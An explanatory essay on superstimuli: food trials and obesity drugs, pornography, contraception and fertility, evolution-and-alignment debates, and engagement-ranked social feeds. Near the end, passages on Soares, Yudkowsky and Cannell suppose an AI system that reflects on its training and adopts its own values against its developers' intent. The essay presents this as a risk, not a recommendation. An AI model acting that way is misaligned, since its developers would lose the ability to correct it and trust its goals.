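The food and drink that people actually consumed contained 1.36 kcal per gram on the ultra-processed diet and 1.09 on the unprocessed one. Dividing average intake by these figures gives a rough estimate of 2.2 kg a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2.3 kg on the unprocessed one. People consumed nearly the same weight on both, so the difference in energy density is enough to account for the extra calories.

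Eating speed probably contributes too. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that people on the ward ate nearly 50 kcal a minute of ultra-processed food and about 32 of unprocessed food. Soft food needs less chewing, so people eat more of it before they feel full. To separate speed from processing, Forde, Heuven and colleagues gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures they eat slowly (*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, 2025). The slower diet cut intake by several hundred kcal a day, according to *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*, and the reduction lasted the full two weeks. An 11-day trial reported in *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* also found that people did little to compensate later for eating less.

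The ward trial provides little evidence that people ate more ultra-processed food because it tasted better, which is the explanation the word "superstimulus" brings to mind. Participants rated the ultra-processed meals about 5 points higher for pleasantness on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did not report being hungrier on the ultra-processed diet.

Hall has since run a second trial to separate the effect of energy density from that of taste. "Hyperpalatable" foods combine, for example, a lot of fat with a lot of sugar or salt, he explains in an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group. Slides by Hall (2024) list one minimally processed diet and three that were at least 80% ultra-processed. One of the three had about the same energy density and share of hyperpalatable food as the minimally processed diet. Hall presented interim results from the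 first 18 participants in late 2024. They ate roughly 1,000 kcal a day more than on the minimally processed diet when the ultra-processed food was both dense and rich in hyperpalatable items. They ate roughly 800 more when it was dense but had fewer such items, and about 200 more when it was neither dense nor especially palatable. If the final results are similar, density accounts for most of the effect and palatability for a smaller part.

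Other explanations remain possible. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2026), a new analysis of the first trial, suggests that people on the unprocessed diet ate fruit and vegetables for their vitamins and minerals, leaving less room for calorie-rich dishes. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a meal matched to it on a dozen nutritional measures. This difference in how the body handles a meal may not affect how much a person eats.

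Engineered food may work differently from the striped rod that excited the gull chicks. People on the ward seem to have eaten their usual volume of food, and they felt full only after eating more calories. That looks more like a delayed signal to stop eating than a stronger attraction to the food. Taste may matter more in a shop, where people choose what to take home. Hall's participants and those in UPDATE had no such choice.

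### Where the extra eating stops

On both diets, Hall gave participants about twice as much food as they needed to maintain their weight, and on the ultra-processed diet they left almost half of it. They were slow to feel full, but they eventually did, even with free food, few distractions and an hour for each meal.

*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a reanalysis of the meals in Hall's trial, found that calories per meal rose with energy density up to a point, beyond which people ate smaller meals. The gull chicks responded to thicker rods in a similar way.

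Body weight sets another limit, because a heavier body burns more energy. A rule of thumb that Hall and other researchers published in *The Lancet* in 2011 gives the eventual change in an adult's weight as

change in weight (kg) ≈ change in daily intake (kcal) / 24

Someone who permanently ate 508 kcal a day more would eventually gain about 21 kg and then stop gaining. About half of that gain would come in the first year and nearly all of it within three. The extra 170 kcal a day from UPDATE would add about 7 kg.

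The formula can also estimate how much more people eat from how much weight they have gained. The average American adult weighs about 13 kg more than in the early 1960s, which implies eating roughly 300 kcal more a day, around an eighth of what an adult typically burns. This estimate ignores changes in height and activity. The increase is a modest change in behaviour, but over years it has large effects on health.

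In Gallup's surveys, where people report their own height and weight, the US obesity rate fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.4% in 2026 (Chivers, 2026, *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US*). Obesity is a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. Government surveys that measure people directly put the rate at 40.3% for 2021 to 2023. In Britain, nearly two-thirds of adults are overweight or obese.

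Weight varies widely around the average. In the same US government survey, 9.4% of adults had a body mass index of 40 or more, which for someone 1.75 metres tall means at least 122 kg. In the early 1960s the figure was about 1%. More than a quarter of American adults are not overweight, though they pass the same shops and see the same advertisements. A small shift in the average can greatly increase the number of people at the top end, but the gap between the heaviest people and the average has also widened. Whether people take food to extremes therefore depends on whether one looks at the typical American or the heaviest tenth.

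### Diets, taxes and drugs

People often notice that they are eating more than they want to and try to stop, but dieting usually works only for a while. In 2001, James Anderson and colleagues pooled 29 American studies of structured weight-loss programmes and found that after five years people had kept off about 3 kg on average, less than a quarter of what they had first lost. One reason is that losing weight increases appetite. Hall and others estimated in 2016 that each kilogram lost raises appetite by about 100 kcal a day, roughly three times as much as it lowers energy use.

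Cutting down on ultra-processed food is hard even with help. Rutigliani and colleagues describe a year-long trial in which 148 people with obesity went on calorie-restricted diets. The researchers asked one group to get no more than 5% of their calories from ultra-processed food, but the group's share fell only from 21% to about 14%. That group lost around 2% of their weight, and the other group lost around 1%. Of all participants, 39% dropped out.

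Governments have tried to change what companies sell. Mexico introduced a tax of one peso a litre on sugary drinks in 2014, and purchases that year were about 6% lower than researchers would have expected without it. Britain's levy, which began in 2018, rises with a drink's sugar content. Manufacturers kept looking for good recipes, but many cut the sugar to avoid the levy, and the share of soft drinks with enough sugar to incur it fell from about half to 15% by early 2019.

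The strongest restraint so far is a group of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and slows the emptying of the stomach. In a trial published in 2021, people who took one of these drugs, semaglutide, for 68 weeks lost 14.9% of their weight, while those on a placebo lost 2.4%. In a direct comparison published in 2025, people lost 20.2% on a newer drug, tirzepatide, and 13.7% on semaglutide. These effects are several times larger than any in the diet trials.

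*In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults have taken such drugs to lose weight, and that 11% were taking them in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. The drugs may explain much of the recent fall in obesity, though the evidence here doesn't prove it. The obesity rate has dropped by 3.5 percentage points since 2022. For the drugs to explain the whole drop, about a third of current users would need to have moved below the obesity threshold, a body mass index of 30. This is plausible, because losing 15% of their weight would take someone from an index of 34 to about 29. Fortune (2025) also noted that more women than men take the drugs and that obesity had fallen slightly more among women.

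YouGov's *Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) found that 28% of 1,103 American adults were interested in taking semaglutide to lose weight and 65% had little or no interest, after being told of side effects such as nausea and vomiting. People who stop taking it tend to regain weight. A year after treatment ended, participants in a follow-up to the 2021 trial had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

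It's unclear whether taking a drug to want less food counts as satisficing, but someone who needs a weekly injection to stop overeating was not satisficing before. On this reading, the use of these drugs by one in nine American adults suggests that ordinary restraint often fails against modern food.

But an agent that cared only about eating would refuse the drug, since it makes food less appealing. People pay for it and put up with nausea because they also want to be healthy, look slimmer or climb the stairs without stopping. The drugs are therefore better evidence for competing desires than for satisficing. They help people limit their eating for the sake of other goals, but only while they keep taking them. American obesity rates had been rising for about four decades before drugs this effective became widely available, so for most of that time people who wanted to eat less had much weaker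 tools than the companies selling them food.

### Income, price and exercise

Many researchers doubt that engineered food is the main reason people got heavier. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that US obesity rose from about 12% in 1980 to almost 35% in 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed within about 4% of its 1988 level. When they grouped 97 countries by income, growth in sales of ultra-processed food explained at most 5.3% of the differences in obesity within each group. They add that the obesity risk linked to such food is no greater than that linked to education, income, sleep or physical activity.

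The steady share is weaker evidence than it looks. If people eat more of everything, they eat more ultra-processed food even when its share stays constant. Companies can also enlarge portions or improve recipes without changing the share. The reviewers acknowledge that the sales figures are also crude, because they include food that people throw away and count drinks by weight.

Convenience and price are a more serious rival explanation. In 2003 the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro argued that Americans gained weight largely because factories had cut the time it takes to prepare food. In their best example, families seldom made French fries when somebody had to peel, cut and fry the potatoes, and ate far more of them once they could buy them ready-made. This could happen without fries becoming any more tempting. Ultra-processed food is also cheaper. Hall and colleagues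 estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for their ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones. Participants in both their trial and UPDATE ate for free, so neither trial measured the effect of price or convenience.

Lack of exercise seems to matter less than diet. Amanda McGrosky, Herman Pontzer and colleagues (2025) compared the energy use of 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to office workers. After allowing for body size, people in rich countries burned only slightly less energy than people elsewhere. The researchers estimated that diet contributed about ten times as much to rich countries' higher obesity rates as lower energy use did.

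The trials suggest that changes in the food itself could account for anywhere from a small part of Americans' weight gain since the early 1960s to most of it. Switching diets changed intake by about 170 kcal a day in UPDATE and 508 on the American ward, and the weight gain implies an increase of about 300. But no population has made that switch. Americans in 1960 already ate white bread, biscuits and cola, so their food has changed less since then than it did in the trials. The part due to food that people find more attractive than anything in nature is probably smaller still, since density and softness seem to cause much of the overeating and people can overeat soft, dense food without especially liking it.

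## Pornography and contraception: sexual desire apart from reproduction

Overeating still feeds people, but people can satisfy sexual desire without serving its original function, reproduction, at all. Pornography substitutes for a partner, while contraception lets couples have sex without conceiving. Researchers study pornography mostly through questionnaires and contraception through birth records, so the figures for contraception are much more reliable.

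### How many people use pornography, and how much

In large surveys in Australia, North America and Europe, between 70% and 94% of adults say they have used pornography at some point. Fewer use it regularly. *Gender Differences in Associations Between Problematic Pornography Use and Symptoms of Depression* (De Luca, Ciocca and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 46% of men and 16% of women had viewed pornography in the previous week.

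The largest recent source is the International Sex Survey, which 82,243 people in 42 countries completed online in 2021 and 2022. *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* (Bőthe, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median participant used pornography about once a month and that the median session lasted 15 minutes. The sample does not represent those countries' populations. Three-quarters of the participants had a college or university education, and people who volunteer for a long questionnaire about sex may differ from people who don't.

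Researchers call pornography use problematic when people cannot control it and it causes them serious distress or damages their work or relationships. The survey measured problematic use with three questionnaires, which produced very different results.

| Questionnaire | Questions | Average answer that counts as "at risk" | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale | 18 | 4.2, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
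| Short version of the same scale | 6 | 3.3, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 9.8% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Brief Pornography Screen | 5 | 0.8, on a scale of 0 to 2 | 16.6% | 28.9% | 7.0% |

Much of the difference comes from where each questionnaire's cut-off is set. The short version asks some of the same questions as the full scale, but a lower average answer reaches its cut-off. On the Brief Pornography Screen, someone who answers "occasionally" to four of the five questions counts as at risk. Its designers wanted a quick test that would miss few real cases, so they accepted more false alarms. Changing the cut-off on a single scale has a similar effect. In *How much online pornography is too much?*, 19.4% of users scored at or above the midpoint of the full scale, but only 1.5% scored near the top.

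People above the strictest cut-off typically used pornography four or five times a week for half an hour, a little over two hours in total. About 10% of them had sought treatment. Another 37% had wanted help but were embarrassed, could not afford it or did not know where to go. Half saw no problem, or no serious one, and so had not sought treatment. Even the 3.2% figure therefore includes many people who don't think they need help. Bőthe and colleagues caution that no questionnaire can replace a clinical examination.

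### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The World Health Organization recognises compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which often takes the form of problematic pornography use, but classes it as an impulse control disorder rather than an addiction. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* reports that this classification remains controversial because the condition has features of both.

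Supporters of the addiction label point out that people in treatment report needing more pornography for the same effect, feeling agitated without it and relapsing after trying to stop. Critics reply that some of these signs, especially needing more, may only indicate enthusiastic use. Brain studies have not settled the matter. *Online Porn Addiction*, a systematic review from 2019, found that the evidence relied on small samples of heterosexual men, each examined only once. *The Impact of Negative Mood on Event-Related Potentials When Viewing Pornographic Pictures* found no link between symptoms of addiction and the strength of brain responses to pornographic pictures, although the researchers had expected stronger responses in people with more symptoms.

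Whether people feel addicted to pornography also depends partly on what they think of it. *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* summarises a model in which some people are distressed because they lose control of their use, and others because they believe their use is wrong. Under the World Health Organization's guidelines, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval does not justify a diagnosis.

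The International Sex Survey allows a rough comparison of the two routes. Agreement with the statement "I am addicted to porn" had a correlation of 0.51 with how often people used it and 0.17 with how strongly they thought it wrong. The second figure understates the role of disapproval, because people who disapprove also use pornography slightly less (a correlation of −0.13). The standard formula for holding frequency constant gives

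(0.17 + 0.51 × 0.13) / √((1 − 0.51²)(1 − 0.13²)) ≈ 0.28

Among people who use pornography equally often, those who disapprove of it are moderately more likely to feel addicted, though frequency of use is still the better predictor of feeling addicted. Disapproval correlated at 0.26 with scores on the Brief Pornography Screen but only at 0.08 with scores on the full scale. Guilt therefore seems to affect scores most on the Brief Pornography Screen, which also gives the highest estimate of problem use.

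### Pornography and sex with partners

Several studies link pornography to sexual problems in men, though others find no link. *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance*, which followed a large sample over time, linked pornography use to young men's doubts about their sexual competence and to worse sexual functioning, but found a different pattern in women. *Associations Between Online Pornography Consumption and Sexual Dysfunction in Young Men* (Jacobs, Geysemans and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 3,419 men aged 18 to 35 and found that those with more problematic use were more likely to have erection problems. *Associations Between Pornography Consumption, Sexual Flexibility, and Sexual Functioning Among Austrian Adults* calls the research inconclusive and cites a study of 1,211 Croatian men that found no link with sexual problems. *Effects of Pornography Use and Demographic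 Parameters on Sexual Response during Masturbation* found that women who often used pornography responded better when masturbating and no worse with a partner.

Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether pornography use or trouble with a partner came first. A man who has trouble with a partner may turn to pornography because it makes no demands on him. Following people over time helps establish the order, but a third factor such as depression could still cause both. De Luca and colleagues found modest correlations between problematic use and symptoms of depression (0.25) and anxiety (0.21), but do not claim to know which causes which.

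Experiments can establish cause, though only for small and brief effects. Sculley and Watkins (2022), in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, tested a popular claim that pornography dulls men's interest in their partners by exploiting the Coolidge effect, the renewed sexual interest that male animals show in a new mate. In their first experiment, 123 heterosexual men rated photographs of women's faces and bodies, watched a one-minute slideshow of either pornographic images or the same actresses clothed, and then rated the photographs again. The type of slideshow made no clear difference to how the ratings changed. Across the whole project, however, heterosexual men who had seen pornographic slideshows found familiar women less attractive relative to new ones. The familiar women were strangers whom the men had first seen a few minutes earlier, so this result is weak evidence about men's interest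 in their partners.

Pornography is unlikely to have replaced sex with partners on a large scale, although people are having less sex than they used to. Jean Twenge and colleagues reported in 2017 that American adults had sex about nine fewer times a year in the early 2010s than in the late 1990s. If pornography were replacing partners, the decline should be steepest among people who use it, but Sculley and Watkins note that in the American data it was larger among people who don't use it. The two groups differ in other ways, including religion, so this doesn't prove that pornography is harmless.

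### Stronger than a partner, or easier to get?

*Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* argues that internet pornography is a superstimulus. People are more aroused by video than by other kinds of pornography or their own fantasies, by new images than by familiar ones, and by material they choose themselves than by material someone else chose. A website with endless free videos combines video, novelty and choice, and many such sites also recommend what to watch next.

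These comparisons show that online video is a stronger stimulus than older erotica. To count as a superstimulus, it must also draw a stronger response than a real partner. Ross-Smith could offer gull chicks a striped rod and a model head in the same session, but nobody has run an equivalent test on people. The nearest evidence comes from the survey by Jacobs and colleagues. Gunter De Win, who worked on it, said in 2020 that only 65% of the men found sex with a partner more exciting than watching pornography. He presented this as worrying, and for the other 35%, pornography may be a superstimulus. But the respondents were volunteers recruited online, and what people say excites them is weaker evidence than what they choose.

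Easier access explains much of the rest. Pornography is free, available at any hour and does not require a willing partner. People without a partner use it more, which fits the idea that it is a convenient second best. According to Sculley and Watkins, women who use it mostly do so with their partners, so for them it accompanies sex rather than replacing it. Ready-made French fries similarly raised consumption by saving people work. For most users, the evidence suggests that pornography appeals more because it is convenient than because it is a stronger stimulus. The short sessions also suggest that this desire is soon satisfied, at least for a while.

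### Contraception and the fall in births

Contraception separates sex from reproduction far more thoroughly. The World Health Organization estimated that 874 million women of childbearing age were using modern contraception in 2021. The United Nations puts world fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in 1950. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration, and more than half of all countries are now below that level. Fertility is about 1.6 in the United States and was 0.75 in South Korea in 2024, but it is still around 6 in Niger.

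Births began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives existed, so the technology can't fully explain the decline. Better access to contraceptives does reduce fertility somewhat. In the Matlab district of Bangladesh, health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes in some villages and not in others. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that fertility in the villages with the programme was about 15% lower by 1996. The fall in Bangladesh as a whole was much larger.

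Another explanation is that people want fewer children. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett found that differences in the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries, though some women may say they wanted a given number because they already have that many. There are good reasons to want fewer children, since more of them survive, schooling is expensive, and women who can earn well give up more income by staying at home.

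These reasons explain the latest declines in rich countries less well. In 2022, Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue reported that no economic or policy change they examined, including housing costs, childcare costs and access to contraception, explained much of the fall in American births since 2007. They suspect that younger adults have different priorities. Many people also have fewer children than they would like. In a survey of 14 countries that the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025, 39% of respondents said that money had limited or would limit the size of their family.

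Contraception lets people act on all these wishes, whether they want a career, a bigger flat or more time for the children they already have. It made sex much less likely to result in pregnancy, but it did not lead people to pursue sex without limit. Americans, at least, later had less of it. So a desire can serve its original function badly even when people pursue it in moderation.

### Why people do not try to spread their genes

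Nate Soares uses this history to argue that people are not fitness maximizers. Fitness here means *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well a person's genes spread through their own children and, with less weight, their relatives' children. He claims that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value, such as art or good food.

*A lot of people want kids*, a page by Soares and Yudkowsky on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives the best-known example. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for the chance to donate to a sperm or egg bank. The banks have to pay their donors, although a man who cared only about spreading his genes would pay to donate.

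The example needs some qualification. A commenter in *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF* found that sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, and that donors must abstain from orgasm between visits, which makes it harder to keep a partner. However, *Ethical sperm donation*, by Gwern Branwen, quotes a report that the average donor at Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, could expect to have fathered 25 children. Combining these figures, which come from different sources, gives an average of 0.25 to 2.5 children per applicant. The upper end matches a typical family, for a few hours of paid work a month. The example still holds because very few men apply.

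Perhaps people would take such opportunities if they thought of them, but working out clever ways to have more descendants takes too much effort. A reply to *some humans are fitness maximizers*, an essay that its author has since marked as out of date, rejects this defence on the grounds that everyone has heard of sperm banks, so no clever thinking is needed.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explained why evolution did not give humans the explicit goal of spreading their genes. Early animals' appetites worked without any understanding of their purpose, like a squirrel's urge to hide nuts. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things their brains already rewarded. Replacing those rewards with the single goal of inclusive fitness would have meant rebuilding the brain, and evolution works by small changes. The goal would also have been useless without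 the knowledge to pursue it, and biologists worked out the concept only in the 1960s. Selecting genes by a single standard therefore produced many separate desires, which Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire".

Soares and Yudkowsky also ask whether people care about their genes. They expect that most parents would eventually accept a treatment that replaced the DNA in their child's cells with other machinery, if it prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. If so, parents love their children but don't care about the DNA itself. They extend the point to AI, as they do with sucralose, arguing that a system that valued kindness only as loosely as people value fitness would invent its own counterpart to birth control.

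### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, draws the opposite lesson in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He thinks the result for the species matters, not what individuals are trying to do, and that by this measure the human brain has been a spectacular success. He puts the human score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape. That seems about right for population, since there are around 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand of any other great ape.

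Cannell argues that evolution could have failed, because an intelligent species might lose interest in reproducing and die out. If this had happened often, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations, and they have found none. One commenter pointed out that there would also be no ruins if intelligence were simply very rare. Cannell's evidence is therefore one success out of an unknown number of attempts.

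The main objection is that selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to its total size. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than their neighbours will spread even if each extra copy in the population slightly reduces everyone's number of young, eventually driving the species to extinction. Another commenter objected that a gene could then be perfectly successful even if it shrank a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it, which seems an odd kind of success. Cannell replied that the exact definition doesn't matter, because humans do well by any reasonable one, and that selection also acts between groups and species. His critic answered that nearly all the selection that builds complex organs such as brains happens within species. The critic has the stronger case on the biology, but the human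 population is impressively large however one describes selection.

Soares and Cannell disagree largely because they use different measures. Soares looks at what people aim for and how far they fall short of the number of descendants they could have, while Cannell looks at how many people exist. Between 1950 and 2024, the world's population grew from 2.5 billion to more than 8 billion while births per woman fell by more than half, so Cannell's measure rose even as people moved further from maximizing fitness. The population grew mainly because fewer people died young. People's desires to live and to have their children live still serve their original function well.

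The two sides also define success differently. One of Cannell's critics guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of what evolution could have "wanted" and called that a failure. Cannell answered that nobody calls a man with $100 billion a failure at being rich just because he doesn't own all the world's wealth. He defines success as avoiding extinction or near-extinction. The definition matters for AI because a future in which a few million people survived on a reserve would count as a success under Cannell's, though almost nobody else would call it one.

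Cannell refuses to count predictions about the future as evidence. That is fair for the prediction that AI will kill everyone, but birth rates are already low. If the whole world settled at 1.5 births per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and after ten generations the population would be about 3% of its starting size. This may not happen, because groups that have large families, such as the Amish, would make up a growing share of the population. Some of Cannell's readers expect natural selection to restore fertility in this way. Others reply that culture and technology now change much faster than genes do, and that children often leave the groups they were born into.

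### Limiting a family on purpose

A couple who decide to stop at two children might still leave more descendants in the long run than if they had five, because they can give each child a better start. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea with records of Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. They reported in 2012 that children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but that having fewer children led to fewer descendants in later generations.

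The couple may instead be pursuing proxies such as comfort, status and sex, which once went along with having more descendants. These are proxies only in relation to what evolution selected for, because the couple never had the goal of leaving more descendants. A dieter who gives in to cake has failed by her own standards, since she wants to be healthy and her taste for sweetness led her to act against that goal. Parents who learn about inclusive fitness, by contrast, do not usually conclude that using contraception was a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines people responding to the idea of living for their genes with "Where's the fun in that?", and he endorses that response.

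So the couple's values now seem to be their own, whatever produced them. People who want to stop using pornography and can't are closer to the dieter, because they are failing at something they themselves care about. This distinction should give AI developers little reassurance, because a system that reflected on its training and decided it preferred its own values would be doing what the couple did, with its developers in the position of evolution.

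The couple's decision also shows that a wish for children, which many people hold very strongly, can have a limit. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the fact that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children as evidence that people don't maximize fitness. It is equally good evidence that people with almost unlimited means often stop at a moderate amount of something they value, although many of the same tyrants never seemed to have enough power.

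## Feeds ranked for engagement: optimization done by an algorithm

Howard Moskowitz needed panels of tasters to find the best spaghetti sauce, and each recipe had to suit a large group of buyers. A social media company can run a similar search for each user separately, many times a day, using data that users supply just by scrolling. Software runs this search by sorting posts by a score. Unlike a person, it has no competing desires to hold it back, so feeds resemble the AI case more closely than food or pornography does.

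### How a post reaches the top

A platform starts with a pool of posts it could show. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, watch it to the end and so on. The software multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the posts in order of their totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

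Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter, now X, used ten such predictions in April 2023. In the weights Twitter published around that time, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a request to see less of something −74.

Suppose the pool for one user has three posts, with these invented probabilities.

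| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger insults the party she votes for | 5% | 2% | 6% | 0.025 + 0.020 + 0.810 = 0.855 |
| A friend shows off a new baby | 40% | 0% | 4% | 0.200 + 0 + 0.540 = 0.740 |
| A builder explains how to cure a damp wall | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.050 + 0.030 + 0.135 = 0.215 |

She has been fighting damp for a year. If someone asked her that evening to rank the posts by how glad she was to have seen them, she would put the builder's first, then the baby, and the insult last. The feed shows them in the opposite order. A reply usually means a post interested someone, but here it means the post annoyed her.

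The negative weight can correct this. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that she will ask to see less of such posts, the insult's score falls by 74 × 0.002 = 0.148 to 0.707, below the baby post's score. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the insult still ranks above the baby post. The correction therefore depends on how often people ask to see less of a post, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe this kind of explicit preference.

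Companies also run a second search by testing different versions of the ranking on different groups of users and keeping the versions that bring more people back. The ranking's weights are therefore partly the result of selection.

### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Milli and colleagues tested whether real feeds behave like the example. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order.

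The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets were spread.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
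| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means that a random tweet from the ranked feed is angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Readers would want to see the ranked tweet more than the chronological one about 52% of the time for all tweets and 45% for political ones. The ranking therefore made the feed noticeably angrier, while giving readers slightly less of what they wanted on politics and very slightly more overall. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking also made people spend more time on the site.

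The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see them, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People who choose for themselves may end up with a calmer feed that favors their own side.

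What people say they want can also be unreliable, as the coffee experiment showed. Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about tweets that people had just read, which is closer to a taste test than to a question about ideals. Still, some people may say they don't want gossip because that answer seems more respectable.

The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covered one moment, so it could not measure whether people write angrier tweets once they learn that anger gets attention. If they do, the chronological feed becomes angrier too, and the comparison understates the effect.

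### Other platforms

The largest test of ranking on Facebook and Instagram took place around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook, but the change had no detectable effect on how they felt about their political opponents. The change of opinion that Milli and colleagues measured after single tweets may therefore not last.

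Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through links from other sites or their own subscriptions, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. Some of the demand for extreme material evidently exists before any algorithm ranks it.

Other audits have tested whether users can stop unwanted recommendations. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation analysed data from more than 20,000 YouTube users and found that pressing "dislike" or "not interested" prevented only about a tenth of them, while blocking a channel prevented 43%. TikTok users have similar complaints about its "not interested" button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to test such controls in TikTok's phone app with dummy accounts, since earlier audits mostly used the website. It cautions that a button may have a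 measurable effect and still do much less than users expect.

If controls work poorly, a platform could base its ranking on users' stated preferences from the start. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults put together news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. Ranking by stated preference looked like a promising addition to engagement ranking. Participants thought that engagement doesn't reflect what users value and that platforms keep using it because it suits their business.

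### How much of the time is unwanted?

A feed can be angrier than people want without taking much more of their time than they want. In *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) measure unwanted time using data from an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

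For three weeks, the researchers paid people in one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. People therefore valued those minutes at less than $2.50 an hour, but this doesn't show that the time was unwanted, since many people would also read fewer novels for money. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

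People in a second group could set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. 89% set limits without being paid to, and over 12 weeks the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which suggests that they had been using the apps more than they wanted to.

That 16% probably understates the unwanted share. People set limits only for overuse they expect, and participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. Overuse on one day also strengthens the habit, which increases use the next day. Allcott and colleagues modeled both effects and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. By that estimate, a typical participant spent about 155 minutes a day on the apps and would have preferred about 107.

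The 31% depends on the model, while the 16% was measured directly. But the researchers helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal use, and they think the limit feature alone would have had less effect. Most participants came through Facebook advertisements, and adjusting the sample to match the American population raised the estimate. The experiment ran early in the pandemic and before short videos spread to most platforms, so the share today could well be higher.

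People don't seem to regret the extra time much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks. The unwanted use, 48 minutes a day, adds up to nearly 17 hours over that period, so the loss is about 27 cents an hour. They put the loss for the whole United States at $20.3 billion a year. Estimates of what Americans gain from a single platform, beyond anything they pay for it, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

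### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 American midterm elections, several of the same economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. Typical users wanted around $100 to do it, so they evidently valued Facebook. Yet once they were free to return, those who had deactivated used it about 22% less than the control group.

This suggests that perhaps a fifth of their earlier use was habit they did not miss once they had broken it. Alternatively, they may have found new hobbies, or their friends may have got used to reaching them elsewhere.

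Participants' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, according to Allcott and colleagues. A later study, which kept people off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks, found an improvement of about 0.05. Paying people to cut down in the 2020 experiment also improved well-being by 0.09, mostly because they could concentrate better. They did not become significantly happier or less anxious. If feeds were ruining most users' lives, a month away from one should have made a larger difference, though a month may be too short for some benefits, such as new friendships, to appear.

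### Wishing that everyone would leave

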